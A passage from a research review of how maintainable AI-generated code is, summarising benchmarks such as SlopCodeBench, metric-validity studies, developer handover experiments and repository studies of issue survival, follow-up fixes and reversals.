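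With only one call to the model, adding an instruction that named the desired quality increased the rate of maintainability issues found by the analyser on all four models. The rate rose by 4.0 to 7.1 issues per 1,000 lines, from between 21 and 29 without the instruction. The answers also became 9% to 14% longer, but this does not explain the increase, because the rate already accounts for length. Cognitive complexity and the scores from a model judge barely changed.

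The benchmark tasks already stated a quality requirement, such as good naming or short functions, so the instruction was a second request for quality. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a developer adds a first such request to a plain prompt.

Another technique fed analyser findings back to the model. Pylint and two security tools checked the code, and the model received up to three findings and revised its answer. The software kept the revision only if it still passed the example tests and had fewer findings. The table compares this loop with a single answer and with the best of four answers. Claude Opus 5.5 judged readability and maintainability on a scale from 1 to 5.

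| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines: single / best of four / loop | Judge's score: single / best of four / loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 / 15.3 / 7.8 | 4.30 / 4.73 / 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 / 21.8 / 11.3 | 3.55 / 3.92 / 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 / 19.2 / 10.2 | 3.74 / 4.48 / 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 / 20.7 / 10.8 | 3.96 / 4.27 / 3.84 |

The loop left about half as many issues as the best of four, yet the judge gave its code a lower score on every model. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, preferred the best of four on three of the four models. Compared with a single answer, the loop's code scored higher on three models and lower on one. Human raters scored it 0.14 points below the best of four, which is within the margin of error. The evidence that the loop makes code worse is therefore weak, but its code was not rated better than the best of four despite having far fewer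 issues.

An invented example shows how a revision can satisfy an analyser without helping a reader. By default, Pylint objects to a function with more than five parameters:

```python
# Pylint reports too many parameters
def ticket_price(age, day, zone, is_return, is_member, has_bike):
    ...

# No such warning
def ticket_price(options):
    ...
```

The second version has a single parameter, but a programmer now has to search the function's body to find out which options it needs.

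Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Only one clearly beat best-of-n on the quality it targeted, and 22 were clearly worse. With that many comparisons, about two techniques would seem better by chance.

The choice of model appears to matter more. Across thirteen current models, those that solved more programming-contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability issues (a correlation of −0.96) and higher judge scores (0.90). The correlation with efficiency was much weaker, at 0.22 and 0.15 on two benchmarks. Three models were far weaker than the rest, which can inflate a correlation, so −0.96 probably overstates how closely maintainability follows capability among the leading models.

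Claude Opus 5.5 helped select the studies for the review, acted as a judge and was also one of the models tested. It may favour its own style, so the second judge is useful. The engineers who rated code and rechecked decisions work with Kadam at Cerby, which funded the research.

### How well the measures predict human effort

An analyser count is useful if it predicts how long people need to understand or change the code. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) summarises a study in which 63 developers answered questions about pieces of code. None of the 121 measures tested correlated significantly with how well the developers understood the code.

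Cognitive complexity has better support. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) combined about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code from earlier studies. People took longer to understand code with a higher score and rated it as harder, but the results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) reviews research which found that nesting, which the measure penalises, does not always make code harder to understand.

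Readability is even harder to score automatically. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) found that no existing model's scores correlated significantly with human ratings. The human raters also did not agree consistently with each other, which limits how well any automatic score can match them. Researchers also have little data. *Back to the Future* (2026) combined the five public collections of human readability ratings with a new one and had only 1,100 pieces of code.

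Experts often disagree about maintainability too. Borg and colleagues compared several tools' assessments with professional developers' ratings of 304 Java files, each rated by at least three people. The files came from a larger collection, in which the experts disagreed substantially on 17% of the files. SonarQube produced many false alarms, while a rival product, CodeScene, did better than the average expert. Two of the three authors work for CodeScene.

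Their main measure, F1, also makes good results look easy to achieve. It combines precision (the share of files a tool calls maintainable that really are) with recall (the share of maintainable files it recognises):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Since 78% of the files were maintainable, a tool that approved every file would have a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be about 0.88, the same as the average expert's, even though it would have found no unmaintainable files. Borg and colleagues therefore also tested how well the tools find unmaintainable files.

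Even the individual findings are open to dispute. Paul and colleagues cite a study of five coding tools in which two people checked a sample of the analysers' findings, and both confirmed only 62.7% of them.

Model judges could detect problems that rules miss, such as a misleading name, but their reliability varies. On CoReEval, a benchmark that Kadam cites, model scores for readability correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. An older readability formula reached 0.31 for Java. *DevBench* (2026) reports a much higher correlation of 0.81 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and human raters, but the ratings covered the code's relevance and helpfulness, not its readability. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that a judge's decisions depend on the model, the task format and the prompt's wording.

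Kadam's own check was more favourable to both kinds of measure. Kadam's ratings of 440 answers had a correlation of 0.79 with the judge's scores and −0.81 with the number of analyser issues. A second engineer rated most of the same answers, and the correlation between the two people's ratings was only 0.66. Because Kadam's ratings matched the analyser more closely than they matched the second engineer's, another rater might have found the analyser less accurate.

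Issue counts can stop matching human judgement when a model edits code specifically to lower them, even if the two usually agree. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55.11% of revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks. An issue count is therefore better evidence when the model did not have access to the analyser.

Evidence on maintenance effort is scarcer. Borg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the number of SonarQube violations in a file was unrelated to how long developers took to fix problems. In CodeScene's own studies of commercial projects, files with the lowest scores had 15 times as many defects as healthy ones, and changing them took 124% longer. The scores may predict defects and delays well even if the smells don't cause them, because a difficult task can make a file complicated, error-prone and slow to change. Comparing paired versions of the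 same file, as in the repair experiment proposed earlier, could separate the effect of the smells from that of the task.

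## Experiments in which the code is later extended

Maintainability is how easily code can be changed later, so the most direct test is to have somebody change it. Researchers can assign the same task on different versions of a program, then compare how long the work takes and whether the result is correct.

The choice of task matters, because a design fault usually causes trouble only for certain changes. Suppose a program searches Python files for a piece of text. Both of these designs work:

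```python
# Design A: one list holds all the file types
FILE_TYPES = {".py": "python"}

# Design B: several functions repeat this check
if filename.endswith(".py"):
    ...
```

To support JavaScript as well, a programmer adds one entry to the list in design A, but has to find and edit every check in design B. This extra work arises only if someone asks for a second language.

### Agents that extend their own code

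*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such changes. ("Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality generated code.) Agents write 36 programs, each in three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. One program, a code search tool, handles only Python in the first stage and adds JavaScript and C++ in the second. Later stages add searching by code structure, automatic corrections and three more languages.

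An agent starts the first stage with an empty folder. In each later stage, it receives new requirements and the files it wrote before, but no record of the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent decides how to organise the code, and a poor decision remains in the code until the agent repairs it.

Hidden tests produce three scores:

- strict, the share of stages where the program passes every test for that stage and all earlier ones;
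- isolated, which leaves out the tests from earlier stages;
- core, which counts only tests of behaviour that the requirements state or show.

GPT-5.5 had the best strict score of the 15 models in the study, 14.8%. Its isolated score was 28.1% and its core score was 66.8%. No agent passed every stage of any program. The strict score is severe because one early mistake, if never repaired, makes all later stages fail. It also reflects correctness as well as maintainability, since an agent may overlook an unusual input that the hidden tests include.

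### How erosion and verbosity work

Orlanski and colleagues measure the state of the code separately from the tests. They first give each function a mass, which depends on its cyclomatic complexity and its length:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. It rises when an agent keeps adding new cases to a function that is already complicated. A program with three functions might have these values:

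| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the settings | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Print the results | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Search the files | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |

Only the last function exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 200 / 246, or 0.81. If the agent splits that function into two 50-line functions, each with a complexity of 10, erosion drops to 0. If one of the two has a complexity of 11 instead, erosion is 0.40. A reader would hardly notice the difference, so the erosion of a single small program is not very informative. Averages over many programs are more dependable.

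Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

### How the code changed from stage to stage

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that growth came from the programs getting larger, but erosion is a share of the total and would stay level if an agent spread the new logic evenly.

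A program called forge, written by Claude Opus 4.7, shows how this happens. In the first stage, its main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and a standard library read the command-line options. By the eighth stage, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, in which each of seven options had two nearly identical branches. It never moved the repeated logic into a separate function.

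The agents' results also got worse as the programs grew. The core pass rate fell from 64.6% in the first stage to 35.5% in the last, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled. However, the later requirements may have been harder. No agent attempted a late stage from a clean version of the program, so the experiment can't separate the effect of harder requirements from that of bad code.

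For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-maintained Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from the history of each:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per stage or sampled commit | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per stage or sampled commit | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
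| Erosion higher at the end | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity higher at the end | 75.5% | 68% |

The averages differ by a factor of two or more, and only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. The figures in the last row are much closer, so growing verbosity is common in human projects too.

The rates of increase are harder to compare because a stage always adds a feature, while a commit may correct a single line. The human repositories also include large, mature projects, whereas the agents' programs were new and nobody reviewed them. The researchers based some of the verbosity rules on habits they had seen in agents' code, which probably widens the measured gap between the agents' code and the human code. The comparison shows that the agents' programs were in worse shape than typical open-source projects, but not that people would have written better code for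 the same 36 tasks.

A prompt telling the agent to avoid very large functions, deep nesting, needless checks and similar faults led to better code at the start, but in most cases the code then deteriorated about as fast as it did without the prompt. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first stage and the last. With GPT-5.5, the prompt reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the strict score also fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, or from 29 stages to 18.

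Newer models have made little progress on the strict score. The table lists some of the 34 runs on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard in November 2026. Effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model does.

| Model and effort | Strict | Isolated | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.33% | 31.63% | 0.559 | 0.158 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.31% | 25.51% | 0.789 | 0.391 |
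| GPT-5.5, high | 14.80% | 28.06% | 0.494 | 0.319 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.29% | 32.14% | 0.658 | 0.376 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.29% | 29.59% | 0.700 | 0.347 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.27% | 27.55% | 0.467 | 0.240 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.76% | 27.55% | 0.495 | 0.240 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 32 stages, three more than GPT-5.5, which gives it the best strict score at 16.33%. Its code is half as verbose as GPT-5.5's but slightly more eroded. Snorkel AI ranks the runs by isolated score instead, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol first.

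### Whether erosion causes later failures

Erosion and failures both increased as the programs grew, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort had the most eroded code of all 34 runs on the leaderboard and the second-highest strict score.

Orlanski and colleagues also checked whether the state of the code after one stage predicted what happened in the next:

| Property of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
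|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicted whether the next stage would pass. Eight other versions of the measure, with different thresholds and different weights for length, had no strong link to the pass rate either. Erosion predicted cost slightly, but the number of lines predicted it much better.

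These correlations have confounders too. A long program often belongs to a demanding task, which would be expensive in any case. A harmful effect of erosion could also stay hidden if the more capable models wrote more eroded code but were better at extending it. To isolate the effect of code quality, researchers would have to give an agent the same task on clean and messy versions of the same program.

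For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) prepared six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behaved the same but differed in how many SonarQube rules they broke. For three pairs, an agent made clean code messier by copying logic, merging functions and adding dead code. For the other three, an agent cleaned up an existing open-source project. The researchers reran the tests to check that each program still worked.

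Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times each on the clean and messy versions of the code, for a total of 660 trials. Most of the tasks took the agent through the parts of the code where the two versions differed most. Its pass rate was the same on both versions, but on clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

This agrees with the weak correlations in SlopCodeBench. An agent seems to do some extra work on messy code but not to fail more often, at least for one model and a single change. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser used to define "clean", but equal pass rates are unlikely to help sell it. Each messy version combined many faults, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

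### Agents on human code and on their own

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, varied the author of the code instead of its tidiness. They took 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two similar benchmarks, and turned each into two steps:

1. The researchers deleted the bodies of the functions that the original task concerned, and an agent wrote them again. Its version had to pass the existing tests without already solving the original task.
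2. The same agent then attempted the original task twice, once starting from the human code and once from its own.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 were each tested on four benchmarks, which gives 16 comparisons. In 12 of them, the agents did worse when they started from their own code than when they started from human code. The largest gap was on SWE-Bench Pro, where GLM 4.7 solved 45.2% of the tasks when it started from human code and 32.0% when it started from its own. Some of the other gaps mean little, because one benchmark had only 16 tasks on which all four models could be compared, so one task changed a model's score by about 6 points.

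The pooled results are more convincing. In 454 cases, an agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other, and in 292 of these (64.3%) it succeeded from the human code. Each agent had only one attempt per version, so chance must have determined many of these outcomes, but chance alone should have split them about evenly.

Some of the difference may have nothing to do with maintainability. Developers working with the human version wrote the tests for the second step, so the tests may depend on that version's details. The models may also have seen that version in training, and either effect would favour the human code.

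Patel and colleagues then looked for properties that predicted which version would succeed. Differences in complexity between the agent's code and the human code did not, which again speaks against complexity as the main cause. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checks its input or handles errors. These simplified functions show the kind of change they mean:

```python
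# Human version: stops with an error if the setting is missing
def timeout(config):
    return config.timeout

# Agent version: returns None if the setting is missing
def timeout(config):
    return getattr(config, "timeout", None)
```

Both versions pass as long as every test supplies the setting. Suppose the next task is to show users a helpful message when the setting is missing. A programmer might catch the error from `timeout`. That works with the human version, but the agent's version never raises the error, so the message never appears.

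When the agent's code contained a change of this kind, the odds that only the human version succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). This result comes closer than anything in SlopCodeBench to linking one kind of fault with later failures, but it is still a correlation. A language model that examined such cases traced the failing test to the changed behaviour in only 20.6% of them.

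### Developers who took over someone else's code

Agents can reread a whole file in seconds, so they may not be slowed down by the same things as people. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. They had published their plan beforehand in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), which makes it harder for researchers to choose a measure because it gives an interesting result.

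The experiment used RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines, and had two phases:

1. Developers added a time criterion to the recipe search. They produced 39 valid solutions with AI assistants and 37 without.
2. New developers each received one of these solutions at random and added a cost criterion, without any AI. Of those who finished, 40 had AI-assisted code and 35 had code from developers who had worked alone.

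Borg and colleagues measured how long the second change took and asked the developers ten questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, about how productive they felt. They also measured test coverage (the share of lines that the tests ran) and the program's CodeHealth, a score from 1 (worst) to 10 (best) that falls with every code smell. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works.

| Measure | AI-assisted code | Code without AI | Difference (95% interval) | Effect size |
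|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to +38) | δ = −0.079 |
| Mean felt productivity | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) | d = −0.21 |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) | d = 0.28 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) | δ = 0.09 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Cliff's δ compares random pairs, one from each group. A value of −0.079 means that the developer with the AI-assisted code finished first in about 54% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. None of the four differences was statistically significant.

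A second, Bayesian analysis adjusted for the first developer's Java skills. The next developer needed an estimated 12.6% less time on code by habitual AI users (interval from 46% less to 33% more). The estimated probability of any saving was 76%, but it fell below 40% when the researchers started from a pessimistic assumption about AI. CodeHealth was 0.10 points higher for these users' code (interval from 0.02 to 0.19), regardless of the starting assumption.

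The averages don't show one difference that resembles erosion. Developers who took over AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% in the other group, usually by adding another branch to the search function for the new cost criterion. But they also removed such problems more often (20% against 9%), and the other group introduced more of a different smell. With so many smells compared, a few differences would appear by chance.

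### What the null result can rule out

If an experiment finds no significant difference in maintainability between two kinds of code, they may still differ by less than the experiment could reliably detect. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 developers in the second phase, but 75 finished. With 75 developers, the chance of detecting a real effect is 80% if its size (d) is 0.66, 57% if it is 0.5 and 17% if it is 0.2.

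The intervals are hard to reconcile with AI-assisted code taking twice as long to change. They are equally compatible with a large time saving and with a slowdown of 38 minutes (22% of the other group's median time), which a company would notice if it happened on every change.

The interval for CodeHealth looks much narrower, but the score is averaged over about 50 files, most of which the typical developer never touched, so a serious problem in one new function would hardly change the average.

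Much of the variation in completion time had nothing to do with the code. Many participants were new to the Java tools or struggled to set them up. Almost half did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers mostly replaced their recorded times with the participants' own estimates. According to the Bayesian model, taking breaks nearly tripled the completion time. Differences of that size can easily hide a moderate effect of the code.

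The second task was also small. Developers added a median of 56.5 lines to AI-assisted code and 80 lines to code written without AI, and one participant reported spending less than five minutes on the edits. Bad design is unlikely to cause much trouble when both the program and the change are small.

The comparison of completion times also leaves out developers who gave up. Borg and colleagues assigned 225 developers to the second phase, and only a third submitted a working solution. Many of the others never started, but some may have quit because the code was confusing, and the comparison would not capture that effect.

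The first developers chose whether to work with AI. Those who did mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor in late 2024, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. They could read, correct or reject the assistant's suggestions, and every solution had to pass the acceptance tests before anyone else received it. The null result therefore applies to code that a developer wrote with an assistant and was willing to submit, and it provides little evidence about code that an agent wrote alone and no human reviewed.

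### Why the experiments disagree

In SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues showed that the structure of agents' code got worse over several extensions, while in *Echoes of AI*, Borg and colleagues measured how much work one extension took. Their seemingly opposite results can both be true, particularly as erosion in SlopCodeBench barely predicted whether the next stage would succeed.

The number of extensions also matters. Erosion rose by an average of 0.026 per stage, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Echoes of AI* stopped after a single handover, when an increase of that size would be too small to detect with 75 developers. Over eight stages, the increases could add up to about 0.2.

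Borg and colleagues' result conflicts more directly with that of Patel and colleagues, who also compared two kinds of code after one further change. Patel and colleagues measured whether the change succeeded, whereas Borg and colleagues analysed only developers who had succeeded. If AI-assisted code had lowered the success rate by 5 or 10 percentage points, as it did for some of the agents, the completion times would not have shown it. Patel and colleagues' agents also worked without a person to notice that a missing setting no longer caused an error.

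None of the four experiments separates hallucinations from ordinary errors. In three of them, the code had to pass tests before the next change began, which would have removed most invented functions and undefined variables. SlopCodeBench does not require this, so a hallucination from one stage can remain in the next, but Orlanski and colleagues did not label the faults. The differences the experiments found therefore apply to generated code as a whole, or to broad groups of faults such as changed error handling.

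None of these studies had people extend code that agents had written alone. Patel and colleagues left this out because they would have had to recruit many developers. Borg and colleagues calculated that detecting a medium effect requires 128 people to finish the second task. If once again only a third of volunteers finish, researchers would need nearly 400 people willing to program for several hours without AI.

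## Quality problems tracked in real repositories

Real projects keep their whole history, so researchers can look up when a problem appeared, who or what committed it, and whether anybody removed it. Experiments can follow code through only a few changes. But in real projects nobody assigns tasks to AI and human developers at random, so differences between their code may come from differences in their tasks.

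### Identifying AI-written code

Source code does not reliably show who or what wrote it, so researchers look for evidence in the records kept with it. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, searched commit records for account names, author names and email addresses that belong to AI tools, and for the "Co-authored-by" line that some tools add to the commit message. Other researchers use AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. In AIDev, some agents are identified by branch names, such as those beginning with `codex/`.

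Such traces show that a tool took part, but not who wrote each line. In *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), one author inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, a person had made them all in 6%, and both had made some in 22%. The rest were unclear. A person may therefore have corrected an agent's fault or added a new one before the merge.

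Mistaking generated code for human code is harder to measure than the reverse, because a developer who pastes in code from a chatbot leaves no trace. Some of the code that researchers label as human may therefore be generated, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Following one issue through a project

To find out which problems an AI-marked commit added, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues compared the files just before and just after it:

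1. They ran Pylint, ESLint and Semgrep, a tool that looks for security problems, on both versions.
2. They matched findings that had the same rule and message at the same or a nearby line. Without this step, a commit that inserts ten lines at the top of a file would seem to remove every old issue below them and add it again.
3. They counted an unmatched finding in the later version as introduced if it was on a line the commit had changed. They counted an unmatched finding in the earlier version as fixed.
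4. They analysed the project's latest version, following files that had new names, and searched for each introduced issue by its rule and the surrounding code.

One of their examples comes from librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. GitHub Copilot edited a script that tests the camera's frame rate and replaced a fixed number with a named constant, but it never defined the constant. In simplified form:

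```python
# After Copilot's commit
time.sleep(DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC)    # NameError: not defined

# After the maintainer's fix, over three weeks later
DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC = 3
time.sleep(DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC)
```

An analyser would report an undefined name on a line that Copilot changed, and only after Copilot's commit, so the commit introduced the issue. The report would disappear after the maintainer's fix. A researcher checking the project would have classed the issue as surviving after two weeks but not after two months.

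The annotators of the hand-labelled programs would have called this a hallucination. It is also one of the few faults with a known consequence in a real project, since the script crashed and a person had to repair it. For most of the issues in the study, nobody recorded whether they did any harm. This fault may not even be included in the totals, because the researchers excluded test files.

### What AI-marked commits added

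The latest version of the paper covers 302,579 commits by five assistants in 6,299 repositories, each with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). Earlier versions gave other figures. The analysers found 484,366 introduced issues:

| Type of issue | Introduced | Share of all issues | Commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
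| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

Analysers detected new issues in only 27,677 commits (9.1%), but those commits added an average of 17.5 issues each.

The share of commits with at least one new issue ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. The ranking by issues per commit is different, with Claude highest at 1.95 and Devin lowest at 0.89. Neither measure accounts for commit size or the difficulty of the work, so both are poor evidence of which assistant writes the best code.

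The most common finding, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every kind of error at once. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote code that loads a data file and silently ignores any failure. A damaged file would look the same to the user as a missing one. The maintainers corrected the code within hours.

Undefined names made up 23,856 of the 28,931 correctness issues and about 5% of all issues. They are the findings most likely to be hallucinations, but the share of hallucinations is unknown because an analyser cannot detect when a program does something other than what the developer asked for.

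AI-marked commits also removed 439,817 code smells, 7,069 more than they added. The counting rules favour this result, since a new finding counts only if it is on a changed line, while any finding that disappears counts as fixed, even if the commit deleted the code. For the other two types, correctness and security, the commits added more issues than they removed, about 1.5 times as many for security.

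Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that 85 were real and 14 were false alarms. At that rate, about 416,000 of the 484,366 issues would be real.

### Why the survival rate is hard to interpret

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues were able to follow 464,900 of the issues, and 105,364 of them (22.7%) were still in the latest version of their project. More than half of the issues they followed were less than three months old:

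| Age of the issue | Issues followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |

The table doesn't show a higher survival rate for recent issues, even though developers have had less time to fix them. Perhaps developers remove most issues within days or weeks and then rarely return to the rest. The age groups also come from different mixes of projects and assistants, which could hide an effect of age. The 22.7% figure describes a single point in time, so it can't be read as the probability that an issue will last for a given period.

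An issue also counts as resolved if a developer deletes or rewrites the file, even if nobody fixed the issue itself. The researchers searched every branch of each project for AI-marked commits, so an issue on an unmerged branch could look resolved too.

The reported accuracy figures imply that the tracking software missed 9 of the 48 surviving issues in the hand-checked sample and wrongly reported 6 of the other 51 as surviving. If it made errors at the same rates on all the issues, the true survival rate would be about 16%. The sample is too small to give a precise correction, but errors of this size can meaningfully change the measured survival rate.

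The study's biggest gap is that it does not compare AI code with human code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues explain that unmarked AI use makes it hard to identify commits that are certainly human. They cite earlier research in which code smells in human-written projects also lasted a long time. Without a survival rate for issues in human code under the same conditions, it is unclear whether 22.7% is high or low. The study therefore shows that AI-marked commits leave many unresolved issues in real projects, but not that they leave more than human commits would.

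### Whether AI code lasts as long as human code

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared agent and human code by tracking lines of code instead of analyser findings. They followed every line that agents and people added to 182 repositories over about a year. Developers changed or removed the two kinds of lines at similar overall rates, but agent code had a 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance (bug fixes, security fixes and reversals).

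The extra work was greater in projects that merged a larger share of changes without review. Each 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with roughly 6% more maintenance of agent code. Review may catch faults that would otherwise need fixing later, but projects that skip it may also be careless in other ways.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines of code written by AI agents or humans, from 2,794 pull requests in 215 repositories. They compared the two groups with a hazard ratio, the rate at which agent lines are changed at any given moment divided by the rate for human lines. Their main estimate was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), so agent lines changed at a 17% lower rate than human lines in the same repositories. By the end of the study, developers had changed 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human lines.

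That estimate gives each pull request the same weight. When each line gets the same weight instead, the ratio is 0.91 and no longer statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The reformatting changes 91% of the human lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests.

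The researchers also sorted the later changes by purpose, using words in the commit messages. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, a much smaller difference than Xia and Miller found. This method easily misclassifies commits. Searching for "auth" (as in "authentication") inside longer words also matched "Co-authored-by", which raised the apparent share of testing and security work on agent code from 3.9% to 29.7%.

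In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) repeated the comparison in 88 ways, each a defensible combination of choices about what to count and how. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of these analyses than chance would explain. Devin works more independently. In comparisons across repositories, its code seemed to change sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, but in only 3 when they allowed for the fact that one commit can rewrite thousands of lines.

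They also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and again found no significant difference in overall lifetime. Whether agent code needed more corrective work depended on how they classified the commits, so the evidence for extra bug fixing is weaker than the 46% suggests. Lifetime is also an ambiguous measure of quality, since a line may last because it is correct or because nobody uses that part of the program.

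### Follow-up fixes and reversals

A more direct approach is to count how often merged changes need repair. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes, edited at least one of the same files and were merged within 30 days. They then used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify whether each one repaired the earlier change or only touched the same file. A person rechecked a sample and confirmed 90% of the repairs the model had identified.

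The final check made a big difference to the results:

| | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference is small, about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests.

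Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, over a longer period, the agent that had made the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, and people opened 27.4%. They did not measure how many hours people spent finding the problems or reviewing the repairs.

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) found no such disadvantage. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones in Python projects. They used SZZ, a method that traces a bug fix back to the commit that last changed the repaired lines and treats that commit as the source of the bug. Agent pull requests contained a commit identified this way slightly less often than human ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four periods examined, and negligible in size there.

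SZZ can identify the wrong commit as the source of a bug, for instance one that only reformatted the faulty line. The researchers also identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "fail", so a commit that corrects a spelling mistake could count as a bug fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked more carefully whether one change repaired another, which makes their result somewhat more convincing, but it rests on only 74 agent and 95 human pull requests with a verified fix.

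*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) applies a rougher measure to a far larger set of more than 60 million bug-fix commits. For each human bug fix, the researchers checked whether AI had made the previous commit to the same file. For all three agents they examined, this happened less often than the AI share of all commits would predict. The previous commit may not have caused the bug, so this is only weak evidence that AI commits are no more faulty than human ones.

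Projects reverse, or completely undo, some agents' changes more often than others', a difference that an average over all agents would hide. The same census found a 34% higher reversal rate for OpenHands, an open-source agent, than for people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that projects reversed 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for human ones.

Developers sometimes record the cause of a problem in code comments. *TODO* (2026) examines comments that mention both AI and a need for later repairs. In 22 of 81 cases, the developers blamed AI-assisted code for errors, redundant logic or unstable behaviour. In 19, they credited AI with improving or checking existing code. These comments link particular problems to AI more directly than the comparisons above, but they cannot show how common the problems are, because few developers write such a comment when the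 code works.

### What changed after projects adopted Cursor

AI can also affect a whole project, for example by making it grow faster. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file.

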